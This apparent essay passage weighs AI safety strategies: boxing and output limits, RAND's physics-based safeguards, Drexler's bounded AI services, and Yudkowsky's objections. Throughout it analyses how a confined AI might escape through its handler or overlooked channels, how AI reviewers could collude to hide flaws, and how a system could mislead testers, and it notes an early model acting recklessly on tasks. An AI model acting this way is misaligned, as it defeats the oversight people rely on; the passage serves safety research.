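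All this takes money and time, and Babcock and colleagues grade containment accordingly. *Light* containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes. *Medium* containment makes the work somewhat more expensive, for instance by keeping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. *Heavy* containment is for superintelligence and should rest on strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around it. Babcock and colleagues doubt that light containment would hold a superintelligence, or that companies in a race would put up with heavy containment.

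Some supporters of confinement agree with critics that it is not a long-term solution. They want to confine a system so that researchers can test it before trusting it, because developers are unlikely to get its aims right on the first attempt. I think this is the most defensible version of the proposal.

Confining an AI system for a few months of testing, while a handful of trained readers see its output, is much easier than confining it for years while millions of customers use it.

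### How much an answer can carry

Information theory provides a measure of how much a limit on output restricts an AI system. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, which lets the system choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, different sequences. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. A 1,000-word report has about 6,000 characters, so it carries about 6,000 bits.

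| Output | Approximate bits | Different outputs possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers of "yes" or "no" | 20 | 1 million |
| 20 answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 32 | 3.5 billion |
| 20 probabilities, each to three figures | 200 | 10⁶⁰ |
| One 1,000-word report | 6,000 | 10¹⁸⁰⁶ |

The clearest case of using an AI system without trusting it is asking it a single yes-or-no question. People can decide beforehand what they would do after either answer. If they could live with both results, the system's intelligence and goals don't matter, because the worst it can do is pick the result they like less. Nobody can prepare this way for 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible reports, some of which might contain a very persuasive argument or a computer program with a hidden purpose.

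Short answers can still be valuable. Suppose a chemist has a list of a million compounds and wants the best candidate for a new antibiotic. The chemist asks whether it is in the first half of the list, then in which half of that half, and so on. Twenty yes-or-no answers single out one compound, which the chemist can test. But those answers also let the system choose which of the million compounds the chemist makes. If the chemist instead wants a compound that nobody has thought of, with instructions for making it, the system has to write something closer to a report. The more different things the system can communicate, the more useful it is and the more exposed the chemist is to its influence.

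The best tasks for a confined system are therefore those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. A simple program can check every step of a suitably written mathematical proof, so a mathematician need not care who or what produced it. The antibiotic is harder to check, since a laboratory test may show that it kills bacteria without revealing a side effect that takes years to appear.

Counting bits also has limits as a measure of safety. Someone who asks 20 yes-or-no questions a day receives 7,300 bits in a year, more than the report contains. Even a single bit can do a lot of damage if the question is whether a reactor is safe to restart. Limiting output restricts how elaborate the system's influence can be, but the damage depends on what people do with the answers.

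### Limits that bind even a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organization, dispute the common objection that a superintelligence would find a way around any barrier. They hypothesize that limits of computation, information and physics bind even a superintelligence, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They don't promise perfect containment, but their safeguards are supposed to "deny, delay, and expose" harmful actions so that people have time to respond.

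Their example uses Alice and Bob, the traditional names in cryptography for two people exchanging a secret message. An AI adversary called AIvan tries to read it. If AIvan can find keys stored on a connected computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They add shielding against stray signals, and then encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they assume AIvan can discover new physics, and they switch to a *one-time pad*.

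A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob share in advance and use only once. Alice combines each letter of the message with the corresponding letter of the key. Suppose AIvan intercepts six scrambled letters. One possible key turns them into ATTACK, another turns them into RETIRE, and there is a key for every other six-letter message too. All the keys are equally likely, so the scrambled letters contain no information about the message except its length, and more intelligence would not help AIvan decipher them.

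Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee than the one-time pad, because it assumes that breaking it would take too much computation. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds to try them all, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a superintelligence might be good at finding one.

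AIvan could still try to persuade Alice to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and that every attempt risks detection. They propose making it harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret so that nobody holds all of it. If AIvan had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of three people, its chance of persuading all three would be 0.8% (0.2³). But the chances may not be independent. An offer to cure a disease might appeal to all three for the same reason, and if they always reacted alike, the chance of persuading all three would still be 20%.

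The main published criticism of the RAND report is that people have already defeated many of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines behind an air gap, and building it took no more than human-level intelligence. The critics also doubt there would be time to re-examine every defense if AI improved quickly. And they point out how much needs protecting, from nuclear weapons to food and water supplies.

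Vermeer and Heitzenrater have a partial answer to the first point. Stuxnet broke no law of physics or information theory, and a defense that sometimes fails may still slow an attacker down. But a developer has to rely on actual equipment and staff, and little about their performance can be predicted from the limits of physics. Requiring several approvals is a more practical response, though it is untested against a superintelligence. The point about speed remains unanswered, because delay helps only if people can use the time.

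The example also differs from a boxed AI in that Alice and Bob want to keep a secret from AIvan, whereas a developer wants to get answers out of the system and use them. A one-time pad could protect the laboratory's passwords, but it would not make the system's answers safe to read. The report's approach fits best where people are defending something outside the box, such as a power grid. If it worked there, it would also protect against an AI that another company had never confined, an advantage even its critics acknowledge.

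### Choosing the starting position

Chess programs easily beat the best human players when both sides start with the same pieces, but a big enough handicap can change the result. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses this to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Elo ratings predict how two chess players will fare against each other. DeepMind's program AlphaZero has an estimated rating of about 3500, and a grandmaster might have 2500. With this 1,000-point gap, the standard formula gives the grandmaster an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.3%. But a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so starting without a queen should reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500. The grandmaster would then be 1,000 points ahead and should score about 99.7%.

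In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blogger who writes as titotal played the program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Without its queen, Stockfish could not reliably beat this amateur opponent. The argument for confinement is that people can likewise choose the conditions a powerful AI system starts under. Before they switch it on, they can decide which machines it runs on, what it can connect to and who reads its answers.

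The experiment probably understated what the stronger player could do. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* explained that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it misses most chances to set traps. LeelaQueenOdds, a program designed to play without its queen, exploits human mistakes and does extremely well even against strong players. The estimate of 200 points per pawn is therefore a poor guide to games against a program like LeelaQueenOdds. A large enough handicap would still decide the game, since no amount of skill lets a lone king beat a king and three rooks.

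Confining an AI system is like making a strong chess player start with missing pieces, except that in chess both players can see every piece and the rules fix what each one can do. Lampson doubted that every channel could be identified, and a developer who has overlooked one will overestimate how well the system is confined. The developer also has reasons to loosen the confinement later, because internet access, better tools and longer reports would all make the system more useful, though each would also make it less confined.

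## The case for many weaker agents in place of one strong one

Confinement is meant for a developer who has, or soon expects to have, a single system too powerful to operate freely. Another option is to never build that system and instead divide the work among many AI systems, each with a limited job. Large organizations already work this way, as when an aircraft company designs and builds an airliner that no engineer could produce alone.

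K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early books on nanotechnology, made the most thorough case for this approach. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could have AI of superhuman ability in every field without building a superintelligent agent. He thought researchers had modeled advanced AI too closely on the human mind. The introduction to his 2018 talk of the same title suggests that the people who first discussed advanced AI extrapolated from human thinking because the systems of the time were too rudimentary to learn much from.

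### General ability from bounded services

A *service*, in Drexler's sense, is a defined task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. The task has a limited budget of time and computing power, and it ends. One of his main examples is translation, in which a system takes in a text, produces a version in another language, and stops. Knowing a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology would help the system translate, but having money or allies, or running for longer after the task, would not. It would use all that knowledge on the text it was given.

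Drexler is responding to Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* argument, which says that systems with very different final goals might all try to stay switched on and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future, but argues that a system with a small task, a budget and a deadline would only waste effort by gathering resources. He also appeals to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its goals could be. If so, a system could be extremely intelligent and aim only to translate one page.

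He expects training to reinforce these limits. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because engineers optimized it for speed. If developers penalize an AI system for using extra computing power and causing side effects, training should similarly remove abilities that its task doesn't need. This works only if the penalties are large enough.

People also want AI that can take on new kinds of work, which a translation system can't do. In Drexler's proposal, this generality comes from the whole collection of services. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*, meaning enough services to cover nearly every task, including developing new services. Suppose a shipping company wants to predict engine failures and no system exists for this. One service discusses the request with the company's engineers, another proposes designs, and others train the new system, test it and monitor it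 in use. The collection can now predict engine failures, although none of the services that built the predictor has changed.

AI research could speed up in the same way, without the self-rewriting system that people who worry about runaway progress often picture. In Drexler's alternative, separate tools improve training methods, chips and tests, and engineers test each new system before releasing it as a fixed version. Makers of self-driving cars already do something similar when they pool the experience of a whole fleet, train a better version centrally, and send it to all the cars.

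### Three claims about safety

Supporters of using many agents often run together three claims about why it would be safe:

- **Each agent is too weak to cause a disaster.** The group consists of *sub-AGI agents*, each of which alone falls short of general human-level ability.
- **No agent sees or controls the whole plan.** An agent might be brilliant at its own part and still lack the information or permissions to turn the project to another purpose.
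- **The agents check one another.** Some propose and others criticize, so one agent's error or deception has to get past the rest.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A group of weak agents, for example, might have no reviewers. In the formula for expected harm, weakness, a divided plan and checking all reduce *q*, the probability that a harmful attempt succeeds. Checking may also reduce *p* by making an attempt pointless.

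Drexler relies on bounded tasks, divided plans and mutual checks, not on weak components. His components may perform at a superintelligent level, and his discussion of checking is about such systems. Developers who want to use weak agents can borrow much of his reasoning, but he never claimed that weakness would make agents safe. Whether weak agents could become dangerous in combination is a separate question, which matters most to those who expect AGI to appear first as a patchwork of sub-AGI agents.

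Dividing the plan helps people understand the system as well as limit it. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that services communicate through clearly defined channels. People can therefore work out from a service's inputs what information it could have, even if they can't interpret its inner workings.

The claims are also in tension. A reviewer must see enough of a plan to judge it and be capable enough to notice a clever mistake, so better checking may require stronger agents that know more about the whole project.

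### A vaccine project

A standard example of the danger of a single powerful agent is one told to cure cancer. It might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, because nothing in its goal rules this out. Drexler replies that medical research involves many different tasks, and nobody needs to give them all to one system. But his account is fairly general, and the reviewer in *Drexler on AI Risk* found it hard to work out how the services would handle cancer.

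As a smaller example, suppose a public health institute wants a better vaccine against a common winter virus. Its staff first decide whom to protect, which side effects to accept and how much to spend. They might then divide the work as follows.

| Stage | What the AI systems do | When they stop | What people approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Summarize published trials and list approaches that failed | At a fixed deadline | Scientists choose two approaches |
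| Modeling | Compete to propose candidates and predict how well each will work | At 50 candidates, or when the computing budget runs out | Scientists choose five candidates, and managers release money for laboratory work |
| Testing | Plan experiments and analyze the results | When all five candidates have results | An ethics committee approves animal studies, and a regulator approves trials in people |
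| Review | Look for errors, missing data and unreported risks at every stage | After a report on each candidate | The institute decides whether to continue, and the regulator decides whether to license the vaccine |

Human approval is required for spending, experiments on living subjects, and treatment of patients, where Drexler thinks human oversight has to be strong. Laws and professional rules already require much of this oversight. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes the same division of work for any large project. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among them with the help of AI advisers, specialized agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

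Suppose one modeling system has learned to exaggerate how well its own candidates will work. It can't order materials or run the trial, and it doesn't choose which candidates go forward. Competing systems may make different predictions, a reviewer may notice the discrepancy, and the laboratory results should eventually expose the exaggeration. The institute loses time and money, as it would with a badly trained AlphaFold.

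The scientists still have to choose between candidates, and an adviser might manipulate them. Drexler suggests judging advice by how good the outcome would be if people followed it. Suppose candidate A would prevent 80,000 illnesses and candidate B would prevent 60,000, but the scientists have a 50% chance of accepting A if the adviser recommends it and a 90% chance of accepting B, because B resembles a familiar product. An adviser rewarded for illnesses actually prevented would score an average of 40,000 for recommending A and 54,000 for recommending B, so it has reason to recommend B or to exaggerate A's merits until the scientists accept it. Under Drexler's rule, the adviser scores 80,000 for recommending A however likely the scientists are to accept it, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers may still reward advice that people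 like to hear.

Dividing the work has drawbacks too. A rare reaction in the trial might make sense only to somebody who remembers both an obscure paper from the literature search and a shortcut in the modeling. Critics of the services model have objected that many complex tasks don't split cleanly, because doing them well requires forming an overall impression and revising it throughout. The institute's scientists could keep track of the whole project, but it would then move at their pace. If a coordinating system did so, it would have access to the whole plan. Drexler treats coordination as one more bounded service, which is plausible for a single experiment but less so for a ten-year program.

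The checks may also all miss the same flaw. Antibody levels are quick to measure, but protection against severe illness takes much longer. If the institute trained both the modeling systems and the reviewers to predict antibody levels, they could all approve a vaccine that raised antibodies but protected nobody. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post about Drexler's report, describes a similar worry about society as a whole. AI services may naturally be better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value.

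### Making collusion harder

If the modeling systems and the reviewers all preferred an outcome that people would reject, they might cooperate to hide it, which would be worse than a blind spot. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged Drexler to publish his ideas on preventing this. Drexler devoted a chapter of the 2019 report to them and expanded it in 2022.

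He thinks collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and know all of this about each other. Developers can try to reverse each of these conditions.

Developers can train the systems on different data and with different objectives, so that the systems are less likely to pursue the same goal. Copies of one model are a poor substitute, because they would give the same deceptive answer to the same question. For some purposes, Drexler would count any number of copies as a single source of information.

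Developers can also deny the systems a shared memory. If each system starts from a fixed version, answers one question and then retains nothing, it can't build trust with a partner or return a favor. Limits on communication make it harder for the systems to agree on a plan. A system that doesn't know who will review its work also can't tailor a deception to the reviewer.

Developers can also reward critics for exposing errors, and arrange the work so that one honest critic is enough to foil a deception. Many of these measures are useful apart from safety, since competing proposals and independent critics tend to improve the answers, and keeping model versions fixed makes results more stable.

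Using more systems could make it harder for them to collude in hiding a flaw. Suppose 20 systems can hide a flaw, and any one of them can earn a reward *R* by exposing it. If all 20 stay silent, each gains *G*. One system estimates that each of the other 19 has an independent 90% chance of staying silent. The chance that they all do is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, so silence has the higher expected reward only if *G* is more than about seven times *R*. With only one other system, *G* would have to exceed only about 1.1 times *R*.

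Having many agents gives less protection when a few can succeed without the rest. One reader of the 2022 version pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it harder to stop a rebel from gathering enough support for a coup. A coup can succeed even if some of the circle stay loyal, whereas hiding a flaw requires the silence of everyone who could report it. Drexler's conditions therefore suit reviewing answers better than guarding something a few agents could seize by themselves.

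### Yudkowsky's objection and Drexler's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, thinks sufficiently capable systems would find a way around such arrangements. He argued in reply to Drexler that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to imagine that people can get them to betray one another.

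The systems would not need to share values to cooperate. Two AIs with quite different plans for the world might both prefer dividing it between them to letting people switch them off. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their goals were direct opposites, or in some equally unusual case. They might not need to make a deal in advance either, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. People couldn't join such an agreement unless they understood the systems as well as the systems understood each other. If they did, Yudkowsky added, they could negotiate with a single AI and would not need several.

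This objection is to the assumption in the calculation above that the systems decide independently. If all 20 systems reason about the problem in the same way, they will probably reach the same decision. The chance that the other 19 all stay silent is then close to the chance that any single one does, so adding more systems hardly helps. *G* might also be enormous compared with any reward people could offer.

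Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general remarks about how smart the systems would be. He claims only that *some* arrangements would prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. He also rejects the picture of 20 minds with wants of their own. He argues that a system can solve problems at a superintelligent level without being such a mind, and that a fixed program that scores one document at a time can't negotiate. Even if the systems had dangerous goals and could infer that others like them existed, they should also infer that some of the others were adversarial judges, which would make collusion risky.

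Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest. He also found it plausible that developers could keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. But he asked how people could use those weak systems to stop somebody else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them for engineering, strategic planning and mock attacks, to help people build strong defenses before the more dangerous systems arrived.

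Yudkowsky considered it riskier to have AIs watch each other for deception than to build one AI that thinks only about a single technology, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds. AIs that watch each other have to think about minds and deception all the time. He expected even the narrower project to fail, but he identified a real drawback of mutual checking, which requires developers to build the skills they would least like a misaligned system to have.

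Drexler is right that one workable arrangement would disprove the claim that collusion is inevitable. But a developer needs evidence that its own arrangement works, not just an argument that a workable one exists. The risk of collusion also depends heavily on whether systems capable enough to be useful would have lasting preferences about the world. Yudkowsky's argument would be hard to rebut if they did, but without such preferences they would have no reason to collude.

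Some readers who found Drexler persuasive still had practical doubts. Language models learn from much of the same text, so it may be hard to make them truly different, and a company that deploys them over the internet will struggle to control who communicates with whom. Another reader thought that careful design and a large number of systems could make collusion very unlikely, but that two systems debating each other would almost certainly collude as they approached superintelligence.

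### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

In 2023 Drexler reconsidered the report in light of large language models. He had expected specialized systems for specialized services, but one general model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He thought the services model still fit, because developers could adapt a general model to a particular role through further training or instructions. But a proposer and a critic adapted from the same model share much of their training, which makes them less independent than Drexler's conditions require.

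Language models also strengthened some of his arguments. They acquired broad knowledge mostly by predicting text, without having to pursue goals in the world. They could predict what people would approve of, as he had hoped, and developers could use those predictions to screen another system's plans.

Other findings worried him. He had argued in 2019 that packing every ability into one agent would be needlessly complicated, but language models had since put broad ability into a single system. He admitted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. A model with no goals of its own could also play a character with terrible ones. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. He still saw no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a group of services, but he thought people would probably build such agents anyway.

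Drexler warned in 2019 that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that a comprehensive set of services could build a dangerous agent for anyone who asked. In 2023 he wrote that if AI developed as his model describes, people should expect dangerous agents of superhuman ability to appear "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-seeking people. A company that followed his advice could avoid building a dangerous agent itself and still sell services that might help somebody else build one.

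## The case against all three proposals

Even if a company restricts its own system perfectly, somebody else could still build a dangerous one. This is one of several objections that apply whether a developer limits a system's abilities, confines it or divides its work. Yudkowsky has pressed these objections hardest, recently together with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded.

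### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a box can work. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they suggest burying the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. The AI would be safe, but it could not cure cancer or invent anything. To benefit from it, people have to open a channel to it, and the AI can use any channel for its own purposes too.

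Suppose the AI may talk only to a woman called Alice, who hopes to build technology that no human could invent. She will have to take many steps that she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can in effect act through her. Because her job is to follow the AI's instructions, she could obey every rule and still do harm. The argument doesn't depend on the AI talking Alice into releasing it, although people often read it that way. Yudkowsky thinks a smart enough AI probably could persuade her, and he once won a bet by playing the AI himself.

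The same reasoning applies to the other two proposals. A narrow system that designs drugs affects the world through the chemists who make them, and a group of agents does so through the people who approve its plans.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that having people check the AI's work first fails where the AI would be most valuable. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

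This dilemma is convincing at the extremes but less convincing in between, because a more useful system isn't always more dangerous. People can check AlphaFold's predictions and machine-written proofs without trusting the system that produced them. Yudkowsky's claim about checking concerns plans large enough to change the world's situation, and most of what people want from AI is smaller than that.

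MIRI has itself made a significant concession by describing a system that could be neither useless nor certain to be fatal. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* imagines a weak AI that extracts the facts from medical papers and rewrites them in a special-purpose language. A second AI would learn only from those facts, with no exposure to human psychology or computer programming, and the project would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI thinks this might be "merely extremely dangerous" and might even produce cures for cancer before it had to stop. It doesn't recommend trying. It expects an AI that keeps improving at medicine to become generally smarter, and it would trust only a handful of people to run the project. The proposal also requires governments to have banned all other frontier development, so that no competitor would rush the project.

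### Would developers keep the box shut?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers won't keep an AI in a box, whether or not they can. Fifteen years ago, skeptics told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Developers now train models on computers connected to the internet, let them run programs, and give them access to people's email and calendars. They do this because an assistant that can read email and use the web is worth more money than one that can't. These models now do far more than people can monitor.

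This prediction about incentives is independent of the dilemma. The dilemma is that no single restriction is both safe and useful, as premises 2 and 3 of the proposals' shared argument require. The prediction counts against premise 4, that developers will keep the restriction in place. An unusually disciplined company could prove the prediction wrong, but Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview fell far short of the guarded box that the skeptics had in mind.

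Incentives can also change. Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects to the book's AI takeover story, in which the developer does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt the system just as uncritically. He thinks job losses, scams and accidents may alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives, and governments may respond. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people respond well to shocks.

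They also argue that if one disciplined company kept its AI tightly constrained, control of the future would pass to an AI built by someone more reckless.

### Too weak to stop anyone else

*AGI Ruin* develops this last point, which Yudkowsky also raised against Drexler, into an argument against relying on weak systems. Yudkowsky calls a system *passively safe* if it is harmless simply because of what it can't do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was passively safe in this sense. The argument has four steps:

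1. A passively safe system does not stop other people from building a dangerous one. "A sponge is very passively safe," Yudkowsky writes, but owning one doesn't stop a rival.
2. Other people will become able to build a dangerous system, because the necessary chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He guesses that five more developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
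3. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a *pivotal* task, one large enough to stop all the others. His example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed.
4. A system that can perform a pivotal task is not passively safe. It resembles the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this.

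If a task of this size were easy enough for a weak system, people could probably do it already. They need AI because the task is beyond them, so they need a system that can work out things they can't, which leaves them poorly placed to check its plan.

One careful developer may reduce the total risk only slightly, even if its restriction on its own AI works as intended. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that six developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If one developer reduces its own risk to zero, the total falls only to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

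*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone could destroy the world. It considers the proposal to build only AI at the level of 2010. The proposal's *safety tax*, meaning what developers give up to be safe, would be so high that many of them would keep building stronger systems.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because it assumes that an AI has to stop everyone else, when governments could do it by treaty. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that an agreement among the major powers would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. But he and Soares have since published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would prohibit work toward superintelligence and might allow some AI far below that level under international supervision. In *Wouldn't some nations reject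 a ban?* they point to eighty years of fairly successful control of nuclear weapons, and write that another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough".

If delay is enough, weak systems have a use, because they can provide cures and better engineering while the treaty deals with reckless rivals. Yudkowsky's argument then applies only to restraint by one company acting alone, and he can consistently accept the same restraint as part of a treaty.

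Governments might not agree to such a treaty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disputes much of *AGI Ruin*, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the world might well respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if everyone recognized the risk. What a treaty should allow is also hard to decide. Aaron Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a treaty would have to cover the whole world, and that countries should stop early because nobody knows where the danger begins. A treaty with a wide safety margin might also rule out some of the more ambitious narrow systems.

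Any treaty would include monitoring, which would face the same difficulty as Aguirre's limit on computation. As algorithms improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

Shared defenses would make a dangerous system less able to do damage wherever somebody built it. Kraus notes that the takeover in the book succeeds partly because AI companies and biology laboratories have poor security, and both could improve it. Weak AI could help, as Drexler proposed. No single improvement would be decisive, but together they might be enough. They would take time, though. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that an invention affects the world only after people have turned it into products and businesses have adopted them, and that each stage has its own speed limit. This is reassuring if it slows the danger, but hospitals and power companies are also slow to adopt better security,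 and an attacker could act before they do.

Yudkowsky's argument therefore refutes a company's claim that restricting its own system makes the world safe. It is a much weaker objection to a company that restricts its system and also supports a treaty or stronger defenses, although most of the safety would then come from the treaty or the defenses.

### Accidents and adversaries

Most safety engineering deals with accidents, such as a worn part or an operator's mistake. Engineers can estimate how often these happen and add a safety margin. A flaw that appears only under one combination of conditions in a million is usually tolerable because those conditions rarely arise by chance, but someone looking for the flaw can create them on purpose. Kraus explains that this is why Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI safety to computer security, where a defense has to hold even in the strange cases that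 an intelligent attacker might find. With AI, the attacker could be the system that the developer is trying to restrict.

Suppose a system could cause harm by 100 routes, and the developer has an independent 99% chance of having closed each one. An accident that follows a random route has a 1% chance of getting through. An adversary that can examine every route needs only one to be open, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

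The weakest point depends on the proposal. In a narrow system, it might be a skill that nobody thought to remove. In a confined system, it might be a tired employee. In a group of agents, it might be the reviewer that is easiest to fool or, if Yudkowsky is right about collusion, easiest to recruit.

A system can behave this way without being hostile. Early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless steps to finish ordinary tasks. An agent that tries every way of finishing a task will sometimes try one that its developers forgot to block.

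An adversary can also try more than once, so its chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on what people do when they catch it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of making people shut the system down for good, and otherwise goes unnoticed. The system eventually succeeds with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. If only 1% of attempts lead to a shutdown, it succeeds half the time. If people never shut it down, it eventually succeeds unless their repairs make each new attempt harder. MIRI complains in its note on medicine that AI companies respond to warning signs by trying one patch after another until the signs disappear, usually without learning what caused them.

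Tests also reveal less about an adversary than about a bridge, which carries a test load in the same way it will carry traffic. *AGI Ruin* points out that an AI that understands its situation can deliberately mislead its testers, even about how intelligent it is. Yudkowsky adds that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", because nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

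Kraus questions this sharp line between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system powerful enough to be fatal. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from each generation how to restrict the next. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that no sharp jump in ability had occurred, even though developers already relied heavily on AI in their research. One commenter replied that this was unsurprising while people still had to supervise most of the work. The observation is less reassuring now that newer models have overtaken the ones they were discussing.

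The same commenter compared the problem to guarding a house against a burglar. The owner can build a wall or leave out fake gold with a tracker inside. Each trick works for a while, but an AI developer is also making the burglar smarter.

### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), arguing that safety measures may make things worse even when the measures work for a time.

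Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher, but she will still fall. Without it she may break a few bones, and with it she may die, so the bystander should refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
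2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** AI will probably be more powerful at its first failure if developers adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. **Common decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Developers should therefore not adopt the safety measures. Suppose AI starts with a power of 1 and doubles in power every year, and a failure does damage equal to the AI's power at the time. A failure after two years does 4 units of damage. If a safeguard postpones the failure until five years have passed, the failure does 32 units.

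The argument doesn't count against sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument more as a puzzle than as a recommendation, and ask readers who dislike the conclusion to say which premise they reject. They consider three kinds of reply.

*Optimists* deny that failure is certain. They have to show that safety improves faster than danger grows, because safeguards that only make disasters rarer also make them come later, when they are worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve that fast, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Near-perfect safety also requires very precise control, whereas almost any blunder by a powerful system does damage. Finally, even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate,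 and one bad period late in the process could be catastrophic.

*Mitigators* reject the premise that failures get worse, because people can limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is harder than causing it, just as cancelling the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing in the stone. Mitigation can also make the time of failure less predictable, which can raise the average damage. In the example above, a failure equally likely after one year or three does an average of 5 units of damage, compared with 4 for a failure that always comes after two. They make an exception for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it, such as handles fixed to the rock, which could be "a great idea". They class containment as mitigation, but a good box might also do both.

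*Holists* look beyond the first failure. They say that people may learn from a serious accident, or that the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm. In the most interesting version of their argument, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues say holists challenge the comparison premise, but this example fits that premise and contradicts the second one, since the first disaster is larger and the world is still better off. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the holists that nobody can be certain of the later disasters, and that an AI industry that looks safe may attract more money and reach the worst disaster sooner. They admit that this case is complicated.

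The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues relax the other premises to allow for probabilities, but they keep this one as a certainty. In the example, the safeguard raises the damage from failure from 4 units to 32, so it is still worth having if it cuts the chance of failure from 100% to less than 12.5%. A developer may reasonably hope to do that during a period of testing, but even a 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century.

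The comparison premise also fits some restrictions better than others. The argument hardly applies to a narrow system that stays narrow, because the damage it could do stays limited. It applies more to confinement, which is often the reason a developer is willing to build the more powerful system. For such a developer, part of the argument holds even if confinement is far from certain to fail. If confinement persuades a company to build a system that could do 100 times as much damage, it must make a disaster more than 100 times less likely to reduce the expected damage.

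## Does a restricted system stay restricted?

Most of the climbing argument doesn't apply to AI that stays narrow. But a developer has to make the system narrow and keep it narrow while customers ask for more, and the narrowness has to be what makes it safe. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly on models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

### One general model, many jobs

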